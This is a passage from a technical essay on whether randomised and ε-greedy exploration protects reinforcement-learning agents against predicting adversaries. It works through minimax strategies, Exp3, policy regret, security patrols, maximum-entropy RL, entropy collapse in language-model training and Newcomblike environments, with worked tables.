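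The limit is very loose, though. In Zhang and colleagues' example, C is about 19,800, while no agent can lose more than 100. The limit is useful only when the action probabilities in the confusable states are almost identical.

An agent may also need randomness when it can't fully observe its state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless agent loses nothing by acting deterministically on any observation that can come from only one state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives an upper bound on the total randomness such an agent needs. The bound depends on how much the states look alike to the agent, and it holds whatever the rewards are.

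After the infection in Åslund and colleagues' example, only the observation "y" is ambiguous, so random moves in x are a waste. When the agent sees "y", its best memoryless policy is to take action a about 1.3% of the time and action b otherwise, which earns about 0.003 more reward per step than always taking b. An engineer could confine random moves to ambiguous observations, but would have to know in advance which states an attacker can make look alike. Keeping a minimum rate of random moves in every state doesn't require knowing this.

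### Other reasons to keep exploring

Some arguments for permanent exploration don't involve corrupted perception. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) lists several reasons to randomise a route, including that the environment may change, that an unpredictable traveller is harder to intercept, and that spreading traffic over several paths reduces congestion.

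The first of these reasons applies to the delivery robot that misses the repaved road, but it doesn't necessarily call for a constant ε. *Tracking Drift* (2026) notes that too little exploration slows an agent's recovery after a change, while too much wastes samples in stable periods, and proposes adapting exploration to how much the environment is changing.

Exploration can also remain worthwhile in an environment that never changes, if there is always something better to find. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) studies a bandit with infinitely many actions and no upper limit on rewards. Neither an agent that stops exploring nor one that only explores can be optimal by the paper's long-run standard. The paper conjectures that the best agent keeps its probability of exploring above zero however long it runs. The convergence results for GLIE policies don't apply here because they assume finitely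 many actions.

For the ambush problem, *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) offers an alternative to fixing ε. The designer sets a minimum average reward, then looks for the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one, that achieves it. Suppose a car has three routes, with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and must average at least 9. The table compares this method with a fixed ε when each averages exactly 9.

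| Method | Route worth 10 | Route worth 9 | Route worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.27 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Maximum entropy | 52% | 42% | 6% |

An ambusher who waits on the car's most likely route catches the ε-greedy car 82% of the time and the maximum-entropy car 52% of the time, although both earn the same average reward. The ε-greedy car takes half of its detours on the worthless route, while the maximum-entropy car takes most of its detours on the route that is nearly as good as the best.

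## The case for choosing the probabilities to suit the opponent

Other researchers accept that an agent may need to randomise against an adversary but think ε-greedy exploration is the wrong way to do it. An ε-greedy agent divides its probability the same way whatever the opponent can do. A game theorist instead calculates a mixed strategy from the payoffs, and that strategy can be far from both always taking the greedy action and choosing uniformly at random.

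### What a mixed strategy guarantees

To prove that no policy guarantees more than the fair coin in the box game, let the foe randomise too. Suppose the agent opens the left box with probability p and the foe puts the prize there with probability q. The agent then wins with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a fixed p, the agent's probability of winning is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. The agent wins with probability p at q = 1 and 1 − p at q = 0. An opponent who knows p can therefore hold the agent to min(p, 1 − p), but no lower. This minimum reaches 50% only if the agent flips a fair coin. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent who also flips a fair coin holds every agent to exactly 50%.

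By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the same is true of any game in which two players each have finitely many actions and one player's gain is the other's loss. The highest average payoff that one player can guarantee equals the lowest average to which the other can hold that player.

A fair coin is best here only because the prize is worth the same in both boxes. Suppose it is worth 3 in the left box and 1 in the right. An agent that opens the left box with probability p is then guaranteed an average of min(3p, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/4.

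| Policy | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|
| Always the same box | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1, favouring the left box | 0.05 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 |
| Left box 25% of the time | 0.75 |

The agent should open the richer box less often, because the opponent will rarely put the prize there. An ε-greedy agent that favours the richer box can't guarantee more than 0.5 at any ε.

The agent also can't use its Q-values to work out how often it should open each box, even if it has learned them perfectly. The foe's best reply is to fill the left box a quarter of the time, and opening either box then earns 0.75 on average, so the two Q-values are equal.

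### Opponents that are only partly hostile

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, studied opponents between a friend and a foe. Their version of the box game is a slot machine with two arms, which decides in each round which arm will pay. Left alone, it chooses the second arm 60% of the time. A number β sets how strongly it reacts to the agent's policy. The machine puts the reward on an arm with probability proportional to

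(its usual probability) × e^(β × the agent's probability of pulling that arm).

A positive β makes the machine helpful and a negative β makes it hostile. The table gives the win rates that follow from this formula for the four values of β they used.

| Machine | Always second arm | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1, favouring second arm | Fair coin | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (β = 1) | 80% | 76% | 50% | 80%, always second arm |
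| Indifferent (β = 0) | 60% | 59% | 50% | 60%, always second arm |
| Adversarial (β = −1) | 36% | 39% | 50% | 51%, second arm 60% of the time |
| Very adversarial (β = −2) | 17% | 23% | 50% | 50.5%, second arm 55% of the time |

Against the hostile machines, the best policy chooses the two arms with nearly equal probability, slightly favoring the arm that the machine favors when left alone. An ε of 0.1 recovers little of the loss. With the friendly or indifferent machine, any randomness lowers the win rate. The agent therefore has to know what kind of machine it faces, or find out while it plays.

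### Games with many states

Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), extended this reasoning to tasks with many states. A Markov game is like an MDP, except that the next state and the reward depend on the actions of both players. The agent therefore stores a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of state s, its own action a and the opponent's action o. The value of a state is what the best mixed strategy guarantees there:

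V(s) = the maximum over mixed strategies π of the minimum over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o).

Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum over next actions in the Q-learning update with V(s′). At each step it finds the mixed strategy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

The players need to randomise only because they move at the same time. In games with alternating turns, such as tic-tac-toe, each player sees the other's move before replying, and some deterministic policy is as good as any random one.

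Littman tested the algorithm on a simple form of two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid. A player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball. A defender who knows a deterministic attacker's moves can block it forever. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze them and used Q-learning to train a challenger against each one. The table gives the share of games each policy won.

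| Policy | Against random play | Against a hand-written policy | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The policy with the best record against the first two opponents never scored against its challenger. Good results against a few fixed opponents are therefore weak evidence of how a policy will do against an opponent trained to beat it. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even with their challengers but did not, and Littman concludes that they had not yet converged.

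All four learners took a uniformly random action 20% of the time during training. This helped them learn about the game, but Q-learning still ended with deterministic policies. Minimax-Q explores at random to gather information, and it also plays a mixed strategy to stay unpredictable.

A minimax policy also takes longer to beat a weak opponent. After training against a random opponent, the Q-learner and the minimax-Q learner both won more than 99% of their games against it, but in 100,000 steps the Q-learner completed 11,300 games and the minimax-Q learner completed 6,500.

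### Why a deterministic learner fails

Minimax-Q requires the agent to observe the opponent's actions. An agent that observes only its own rewards has to learn by trial and error, which the opponent can exploit if the learning rule is deterministic.

UCB1 makes no random moves, so an opponent that knows the rule can run a copy of it, predict which box the agent will open next and put the prize in the other one. The agent then wins nothing in n rounds. Since every prize went into one of two boxes, one box must have held the prize in at least half of the rounds, and an agent that always opened that box would have won at least n/2 prizes. The agent's regret is therefore at least n/2, so it grows at least linearly with the number of rounds. The same argument applies to every deterministic learning rule.

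An ε-greedy learner does only slightly better. It wins ε/2 of the rounds, so its regret over n rounds is at least (1 − ε)n/2. With ε = 0.1, it wins about 500 of 10,000 rounds. If ε instead falls as 0.9/t, where t is the round number, it wins about four of them.

Choosing by a fair coin flip wins 5,000 rounds against the foe, but it also wins only 5,000 if the prize is in the left box every time. Its regret in that case is 5,000, because it never adjusts to past results. A good learner would do about as well as the coin flip against the foe, and about as well as always choosing the better box against an opponent with a fixed habit.

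### Exp3

Auer and colleagues gave an algorithm that does both, in the paper that dropped the statistical assumptions about slot machines. They called it Exp3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a weight for each of the K actions, all equal to 1 at the start, and has one parameter, γ, which has nothing to do with the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

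1. It gives action i the probability (1 − γ) × (the weight of i ÷ the sum of all weights) + γ/K.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and receives the reward.
3. It divides the reward by the probability with which it chose that action. This is the action's estimated reward for the round, and the estimate for every other action is 0.
4. It multiplies each action's weight by e^(γ × estimated reward ÷ K).

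The division in the third step, called importance weighting, compensates for the agent seeing only one action's reward. An action with a probability of 5% and a reward of 1 gets an estimate of 20 when the agent takes it and 0 when it doesn't, so its average estimate is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which matches the actual reward.

The term γ/K guarantees every action a minimum probability, so the agent will notice if an action that used to be poor becomes good. It also limits the estimates to K/γ, so one lucky draw can't multiply a weight by more than e.

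Exp3 changes its probabilities gradually. With two boxes and γ = 0.1, one win in the left box raises the probability of opening it again from 50% to 52.2%. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 whose estimates start at zero would open the left box 95% of the time after the same win.

Auer and colleagues prove that with the right γ, Exp3's expected regret over n rounds is at most

2.63 × √(nK ln K).

For two boxes and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 310 and the right γ is about 0.009. The table compares the expected number of wins over those rounds. The Exp3 figure for a prize always on the left is an estimate from the update rule, and the others follow from the results above.

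| Agent | Prize always on the left | Foe |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | about 9,980 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | about 9,500 | 500 |
| Fair coin | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exp3, γ = 0.009 | about 9,800 | 4,690 to 5,000 |

Exp3 protects the agent against the foe by dividing most of the probability between the boxes according to their weights. At γ = 0.009, this share is 99.1%, all of which an ε-greedy agent would put on a single action. If the foe keeps filling the less likely box, that box's weight catches up and the probabilities stay close to 50%. If the prize is always on the left, the left box's weight keeps growing and the agent ends up opening it more than 99% of the time. Exp3 also gives each box a minimum probability, which has the same form as the one in ε-greedy exploration, with γ in place of ε. This minimum isn't the source of the protection. It is less than half a percent at γ = 0.009, and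 the right γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The bound applies to regret averaged over the agent's random draws. In a single run, regret can reach the order of n^(3/4), or about 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. Auer and colleagues give a modified version of the algorithm whose regret stays near the order of √n with high probability. Another version starts with a large γ and lowers it in stages, so the engineer doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance.

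They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any learner and any n, some set of arms causes an expected regret of at least √(nK)/20, or n/20 if that is smaller. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic regret of UCB1, because the difficult set of arms depends on n. When n is larger, the arms in that set differ less, so the learner still can't tell them apart in time.

### The price in a fixed environment

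An engineer who chooses Exp3 gives up some efficiency when no adversary is present. The table compares the proven limits on regret for two arms with a gap of 0.1.

| Rounds | UCB1, fixed rewards only | Exp3, any rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 3,097 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,474 | 30,966 |

Later researchers looked for algorithms that do well in both settings without knowing in advance which one they face. Zimmert and Seldin (2021) proved that their method, Tsallis-INF, achieves regret of order √(nK) against an adversary and of order ln n when the rewards have fixed averages. It differs from Exp3 mainly in how it lowers an action's probability as the action's estimated record falls behind. Exp3 lowers it exponentially until it reaches the floor, while Tsallis-INF lowers it in inverse proportion to the square of the shortfall and has no fixed floor. When the averages are fixed, the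 chance of choosing a worse action then shrinks roughly as 1/n, like the fading ε schedules that suit a bandit problem. Against an adversary, no action stays ahead for long, so the probabilities remain spread out. Exploration therefore fades only if the environment turns out to be fixed.

Exp3 has no states, but its method extends to tasks with multiple steps and states. Luo, Wei and Lee (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, run an exponential-weight learner in every state and add a bonus for visiting states the agent rarely reaches. An adversary can change the losses in every episode, but the rules for moving between states, which the agent doesn't know, stay fixed. Under these conditions, regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

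### When the adversary reacts to past play

The Exp3 bound also holds when the adversary picks each round's rewards after seeing all the agent's earlier draws. An agent can therefore approach the minimax value of a game without being given its payoffs in advance. In the game with prizes of 3 and 1, a version of Exp3 needs only the number of boxes, which is two, and the range of payoffs, which is 0 to 3. Its average payoff per round approaches at least 0.75, whatever the adversary does.

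But regret is a less useful measure against an adversary that reacts. It compares the agent's reward with what a fixed action would have earned over the same rounds, assuming the adversary would have set the same rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the adversary would have responded differently to a different choice. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned by taking the fixed action from the start, given how the adversary would have reacted.

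By this measure, no algorithm is safe against every adversary. Suppose the adversary watches only the first round. If the agent opens the left box, the adversary leaves both boxes empty from then on, and if the agent opens the right box, it puts a prize in both boxes every round. An agent that chooses its first box by flipping a fair coin loses half of all the available reward on average. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round both boxes always have the same contents.

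An adversary can exploit Exp3 by repeating its calculations and setting the loss for each action equal to that action's current probability. Arora and colleagues report that Exp3's probabilities then converge to uniform, so in a game with two actions it keeps losing about 0.5 per round. Against this adversary, the average loss of an agent that always chose the same action would go to zero.

An agent can repair the guarantee if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The agent divides the game into blocks longer than m, repeats one action throughout each block, and updates its weights only at the end. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the agent receives the rewards it would get if it always took that action. If the agent uses Exp3 this way, its policy regret over n rounds grows as n^(2/3). This guarantee is considerably weaker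 than one that grows as √n. For a million rounds, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and √n is 1,000.

This repair is a bad idea in the box game. An opponent might remember only the previous round and always fill the box that the agent did not open in it. Against this opponent, an agent that repeats each choice for 100 rounds wins at most one round of every 100. Its policy regret is still close to zero, because an agent that always opened the same box would also win almost nothing. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin wins half of the rounds, and one that switches boxes every time wins all of them.

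*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. This opponent is a counterexample, because the block learner's ordinary regret against it is nearly half the number of rounds or more. An engineer therefore has to decide which kind of regret matters more. Ordinary regret suits an opponent who tries to guess the next move, while policy regret suits one whose later behaviour the agent can influence. Low regret of either kind doesn't rule out an opponent exploiting the learner's update rule.

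### Patrols against an unknown attacker

A mixed strategy depends on the payoffs, but a security service often doesn't know what an attacker wants. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) considers drones that patrol a region in a humanitarian crisis. It assumes that an attacker knows the patrol's policy and current state, while the designer knows nothing about the attacker's aims or abilities. As with the car that had three routes, the designer looks for the policy with the highest entropy that still earns a minimum expected reward.

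The entropy of a choice is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95:5 choice has 0.29 bits, and a choice that is certain has 0. Paruchuri and colleagues add up the entropies of all states, weighting each by how often the agent is expected to visit that state. They use entropy because it sets a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs to identify the agent's action.

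The experiments used ten randomly generated patrol tasks with 28 to 40 states. The maximum entropy averaged 8.89, and a patrol that reached it earned about 50% of the best possible reward. A patrol that gave up no reward had to follow a deterministic policy. In a simulated attack on a patrol with an entropy of 8, the attacker needed about nine questions on average to work out the patrol's actions.

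Maximising entropy exactly is slow, so they also propose a faster method. It finds the policy with the highest reward among those that give each of the K actions a probability of at least β/K. The designer can adjust β to reach the required reward. The next table gives their results for one example. The percentages assume a maximum reward of 32, which follows from their other figures for it.

| β | Expected reward | Share of maximum | Entropy |
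|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28.57 | 89% | 4.24 |
| 0.4 | 25.57 | 80% | 6.82 |
| 0.6 | 22.84 | 71% | 8.69 |
| 0.8 | 20.57 | 64% | 9.88 |

This faster method is ε-greedy exploration with ε = β, because once every action has its minimum probability, the agent maximises its reward by putting all the remaining probability on one action. Like Sarsa, the method accounts for the agent's own random moves when choosing that action. At the same reward, full entropy maximisation produced only 10% more entropy on average and took about seven times as long.

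That result counts against the view that ε-greedy exploration is the wrong kind of randomness. If the designer has no idea what an attacker wants, an ε-greedy policy can come close to the best available. But the useful values of ε in the table are far above the 0.01 or 0.05 that engineers often leave in place at the end of training. The difference between the methods can also exceed 10%. In the three-route car example, the maximum-entropy policy has almost 50% more entropy than the ε-greedy one.

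Randomness sacrifices more reward when agents have to work together. Paruchuri and colleagues tested pairs of drones that must fire at the same side of a road to destroy a landmine, without communicating. If the drones fire at different sides, they damage the road and incur a large penalty. In tasks lasting three steps, pairs that kept 90% of the maximum reward had an entropy of 1.06, compared with 3.62 for pairs that kept 50%. Unlike the single drones, the pairs did not reach the maximum entropy even at 50%. Dividing the penalty for firing at different sides by 12 in one task raised the achievable entropy from 1.87 to 2.53.

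The strategy with the highest entropy can still be less safe than a less random one. In the game with prizes of 3 and 1, the fair coin has the highest entropy but guarantees only 0.5, while the 25:75 mixture guarantees 0.75. A designer who knows the payoffs should therefore use them to set the probabilities. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) covers this case. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which several possible attackers observe before they act, and chooses the one that earns the most given how they will respond. *Security via Strategic Randomization* (Tambe and Ordonez) describes the ARMOR project, which developed randomised patrol plans that an attacker can't predict even after watching them for a long time.

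### Maximum-entropy learning and the worst case

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its total reward plus a coefficient times the entropy of its choices. It therefore randomises most where the actions are about equally good and least where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that this protects the agent against certain changes to the rewards and to the rules of the environment.

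For rewards, the adversary may replace the original reward r(a) for each action with a new reward r′(a), as long as

log Σ e^(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ B,

where the sum covers all actions and B is the adversary's budget. The agent's reward for one action can fall a little, but then the rewards for other actions can't fall as much and may have to rise. When the task has several steps, the limit applies to the total over an episode, averaged over the states the agent visits, so the adversary can concentrate on the places where the agent goes most often.

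For a single choice and an entropy coefficient of 1, the worst result the adversary can cause is exactly

average original reward + entropy − B,

with entropy in natural logarithms. B is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also has the best worst case. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two arms that pay 2 and 1. The next table uses B = ln 2, the smallest budget that allows the adversary to leave the rewards unchanged.

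| Policy | Chance of the better arm | Average reward, unchanged | Average reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| Maximum entropy | 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The adversary can do the most harm to an agent using the maximum-entropy policy by setting the reward of both arms to 1.62. As in the box game, the agent then does equally well whichever action it takes. An ε-greedy agent could match this policy by using ε = 0.54 when there are only two arms. It generally couldn't with more arms, because it gives all the non-greedy actions the same probability even if some have much lower rewards than others.

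The theorem covers rewards that differ from those used in training, but not reward poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training itself.

The result for changes in the environment's rules is weaker. The adversary can change the transition probabilities from p to p′, but the total of log Σ (p/p′) over the agent's path must stay within a limit on average. The ratio is large when a transition that was likely in training becomes very unlikely, as when someone puts an obstacle on the usual route. Within the limit, the adversary can make big changes in a few states or small changes in many. The limit covered by the guarantee is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes.

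To get this protection, the agent has to train on a modified, more pessimistic reward:

(1 ÷ the number of steps) × log r + the entropy of the next state.

Maximum-entropy learning with this reward maximises a lower bound on the original reward under the worst permitted change. The bound could be well below what the agent would earn. The original rewards must also be positive. The entropy of the next state is hard to calculate without a good model of the environment, unless that entropy is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine add that the method may not protect against the changes that researchers in robust control usually study.

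Their experiments mostly use the ordinary form of the algorithm, which still did better than standard reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the shift in the hole's position that would hurt each policy most. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy solved the task, and neither did at larger distances. Another test pushed an object off course partway through. Only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the bigger disturbances, so a small entropy bonus may give little protection.

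They also tested whether any kind of noise would work as well. An agent had to cross an area with penalty zones near the start and then met a new obstacle further on. The maximum-entropy agent moved almost deterministically past the penalty zones, varied its route later, and often got round the obstacle. An agent trained by standard methods always hit the obstacle. Adding random noise to its actions meant it could get round the obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalty zones. ε-greedy exploration has the same drawback, because the agent is as likely to move randomly beside the penalty zones as anywhere else.

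### When entropy disappears by itself

An agent can also become nearly deterministic by accident. This is now a common problem in the reinforcement learning of language models. There, the policy is the model's probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that policy entropy fell sharply early in training unless the researchers intervened, and that performance then stopped improving. Across their runs, performance R and entropy H closely followed the formula

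R = b − a·e^H,

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. As entropy falls, performance rises, but more and more slowly, and it reaches its limit of b − a when entropy is zero. The model is in effect exchanging entropy for performance, and it can't improve further once it has none left.

Training raises the probability of tokens that lead to better-than-average results. If those tokens were already likely, the model's probabilities become more concentrated and entropy falls. If they were unlikely, entropy can rise. Cui and colleagues found that the first case dominates for most of training, and that a small share of tokens causes much of the fall. They restricted the updates for those tokens, which kept entropy higher and improved the final results.

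These experiments have no adversary, and the researchers want to preserve entropy so that the model keeps finding new solutions. But a designer who relies on a random policy for protection could lose that randomness in the same way during further training, so it makes sense to monitor entropy.

An exploration floor would work poorly for a language model. With ε = 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and one of them could ruin a calculation. The model should randomize where several continuations are reasonable.

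## Does a small chance of random action stop an opponent that predicts?

Åslund and colleagues cite the box game as evidence that ε-greedy exploration helps against an adversary. Leike and colleagues' experiment with that game supports the claim only weakly. One of their agents used its random moves to avoid being predicted, but this worked only while ε was large.

### Three rooms and two boxes

The Friend or Foe environment is a small grid in which the agent moves left, right, up or down. In each episode, the agent starts in a green, white or red room and opens one of two boxes by walking into it. A friend chooses which box holds the prize in the green room, chance decides in the white room, and a foe chooses in the red room.

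The friend and the foe forecast the agent's next choice with a version of fictitious play, a game theory method in which a player assumes that its opponent will keep choosing as it has in the past. Suppose each new forecast gives 20% weight to the latest choice and 80% to the previous forecast. If the forecast for the left box starts at 50% and the agent opens that box three times, the forecast rises to 60%, 68% and 74%. The friend would then put the next prize in the left box, and the foe would put it in the right one.

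According to the tests in Leike and colleagues' published code, the agent can reach a box from its starting point by moving three steps up and one to the side. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends after 100 steps if the agent hasn't opened a box. In one test, the agent opens the left box for 1,000 episodes, and its average final reward must be above 35 with the friend, between 14 and 35 in the white room, and below 14 with the foe. These ranges fit a prize of 50 and no extra penalty for an empty box. With those values, an agent that walks straight to a box would earn 46 if it finds the prize and −4 if it doesn't. In the foe's room, choosing a box by flipping a fair coin would earn 21 on average.

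Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent:

- Rainbow is an extension of Q-learning that estimates Q-values with a neural network. It explored ε-greedily, with ε falling in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps.
- A2C has no ε. Its network outputs the action probabilities directly, and training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. A bonus for policy entropy discourages it from becoming deterministic. In this environment, the weight of the bonus fell to 0 or 0.01 over 500,000 steps.

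The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. They also trained agents separately in each room, so no agent had to work out whether it was facing a friend or a foe.

### What the agents learned

Both agents found the best behaviour with the friend on most seeds. Rainbow also did well in the white room on most seeds.

In the foe's room, Rainbow learned to always move up, so it kept bumping into the top wall until a random move sent it left or right into a box. Leike and colleagues report that this worked reasonably well at first but became a poor strategy once ε was small. A2C learned a random policy and came close to the best result in all three rooms.

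A2C can learn to choose each box half the time because it adjusts its probabilities gradually. If it starts to favour the left box, the foe fills the right box. The agent then does better than expected when it goes right, so training moves the probabilities back towards 50%. The learning rate also fell to zero by step 900,000, which fixed the policy for the rest of the run.

Because some runs were dropped, the remaining 15 may make A2C look more reliable against a predicting adversary than it is. Leike and colleagues explain that A2C is sometimes unstable because its entropy collapses, leaving the policy nearly deterministic. The foe would beat such a policy almost every time.

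"Best" here means best for an agent with no memory of earlier episodes. An agent with memory could beat the coin flip by alternating between the two boxes. Each choice pushes the foe's forecast for that box above 50%, so the foe fills the other box, which the agent opens next. This deterministic agent would earn 46 in every episode after the first. A foe with a better forecasting method would soon notice the pattern, but an agent that flips a fair coin would still win half the time.

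### Why bumping into the wall stops working

When "up" is the greedy action, left and right each have a probability of ε/4. The agent therefore moves sideways with probability ε/2 per step, which takes 2/ε steps on average. A sideways move on the way up also determines which box the agent enters, because it then climbs straight into the box above it.

The next table shows what an agent that always rates "up" highest would earn in the foe's room, given the map and rewards above.

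| ε | Average wait for a sideways move | Episodes that reach a box | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 steps | 100% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 10 steps | 100% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 20 steps | 99% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 40 steps | 92% | −14 |
| 0.01 | 200 steps | 39% | −69 |

At ε = 0.01, the agent has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of moving sideways within 100 steps. It finds the prize in half of the episodes where it moves sideways, so it wins about 20% of all episodes and spends most of its time at the wall.

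An agent that walks to the same box every time earns −4, even though the foe always leaves that box empty. The wall-bumping agent does better than this until ε falls below about 0.07, which happened after about 845,000 steps on Rainbow's schedule, more than four-fifths of the way through training. Rainbow then had little experience from which to learn a better strategy, because at ε = 0.01 an agent that kept bumping into the wall would reach a box only about 500 times in the last 100,000 steps.

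Waiting causes this loss. The foe still can't predict which way the agent will go, so if waiting carried no penalty and episodes had no time limit, an agent with ε = 0.001 would also win half the time.

A Q-learner with accurate Q-values would stop bumping into the wall. While it keeps bumping, the foe can't predict its choice, and a step into either box is worth 24 on average. Bumping the wall once more first lowers that to 23. But if the agent starts walking into the same box every time, the foe empties that box and the box's value drops sharply. Rainbow also learns from a store of its 10,000 latest transitions, so its estimates lag behind the foe's changes. These effects probably left the estimated value of waiting higher than that of either box.

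### Using ε as a coin

Rainbow won half of the boxes it opened because its greedy action was "up", so it opened a box only when it acted randomly, and it was equally likely to open either one. By contrast, an agent at the top of the room that chose ε-greedily between left and right would win only ε/2 of the time, or 0.5% at Rainbow's final ε of 0.01.

An exploration floor can therefore make an agent unpredictable if the greedy action doesn't commit it to either choice. This requires a task with such an action and an agent that can wait without losing too much. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example is similar in that the agent does well by staying put and occasionally moving at random.

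In Friend or Foe, an engineer could avoid the wait by adding an action that opens one of the boxes at random. An agent with ε = 0 could then take that action every time and earn 21. The foe couldn't predict which box would open, even though the agent's policy would be deterministic.

The experiment didn't test an exploration floor directly, because it didn't include a Q-learner with a constant ε. The calculation suggests that a floor of 0.1 would have kept Rainbow's method slightly profitable, while a floor of 0.05 would not have.

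### Policies that survive the environment's response

The foe's room is one of many environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But if many such cars always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut them off. Journeys then take much longer than the trial suggested, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefits.

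Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it uses is still the best one after the environment has responded to that policy. Their theorem that an agent can settle only on such a policy covers the states it visits infinitely often, if it meets two conditions:

- In the limit, it takes the actions with the highest Q-values.
- If its policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true values under that policy.

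Q-learning and Sarsa meet the condition on Q-values if the agent tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and a small change in policy has only a small effect on the environment. The theorem therefore covers the GLIE agents that are guaranteed to find the best policy in a fixed environment. Three of Bell and colleagues' examples show that this guarantee fails when the environment depends on the agent's policy.

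| Task | Best policy and its average reward | Strongly ratifiable policies and their average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time: 5 | Each city half the time: 5 |
| Newcomb's problem | Always take one box: 10 | Always take both boxes: 5 |
| Coordination game | Always a: 2 | Always a: 2; always b: 1; a one-third of the time: 0.67 |

In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The traveller earns 10 if they end up in different cities. Death is easier to beat than the foe in the box game, which always fills the box the agent is less likely to choose. A traveller who goes to one city 95% of the time survives 9.5% of the time, while an agent who chooses one box 95% of the time wins only 5% of the time.

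In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box always contains 5, and a predictor may put 10 in an opaque box. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the agent's probability of taking only that box. Whatever the predictor has done, the agent gets 5 more by taking both boxes, so it learns to take both and finds the opaque box empty. An agent that reliably took only the opaque box would earn 10, so predictability would help here. With ε = 0.1, the agent that prefers both boxes earns 5.25 on average.

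In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent that uses the same policy. Each earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always chooses b can't gain by switching to a for one round, because its opponent is still playing b. It can therefore settle on a policy that earns half as much as the best one.

The theorem is more reassuring in a game where the opponent's gain is the agent's loss. Against an opponent who sees the policy and responds as well as possible, only a strategy that guarantees the minimax value can be ratifiable. So if a value-based learner settles on a policy in such a game, that policy is safe.

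### Why an ε-greedy agent keeps switching

Bell and colleagues also prove that every environment with a continuous response has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but an agent may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and an ε-greedy agent with a small ε always favours one city. Bell and colleagues conclude that an ε-greedy agent can't converge to any policy there if its ε falls to zero while it keeps exploring.

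A constant ε doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ε = 0.1 and staying in Damascus is the greedy action. The traveller stays 95% of the time, so Death also comes to Damascus 95% of the time. Staying is then worth 0.5 and fleeing is worth 9.5. The greedy action therefore keeps changing, as in the box game, and this happens at any ε below 1.

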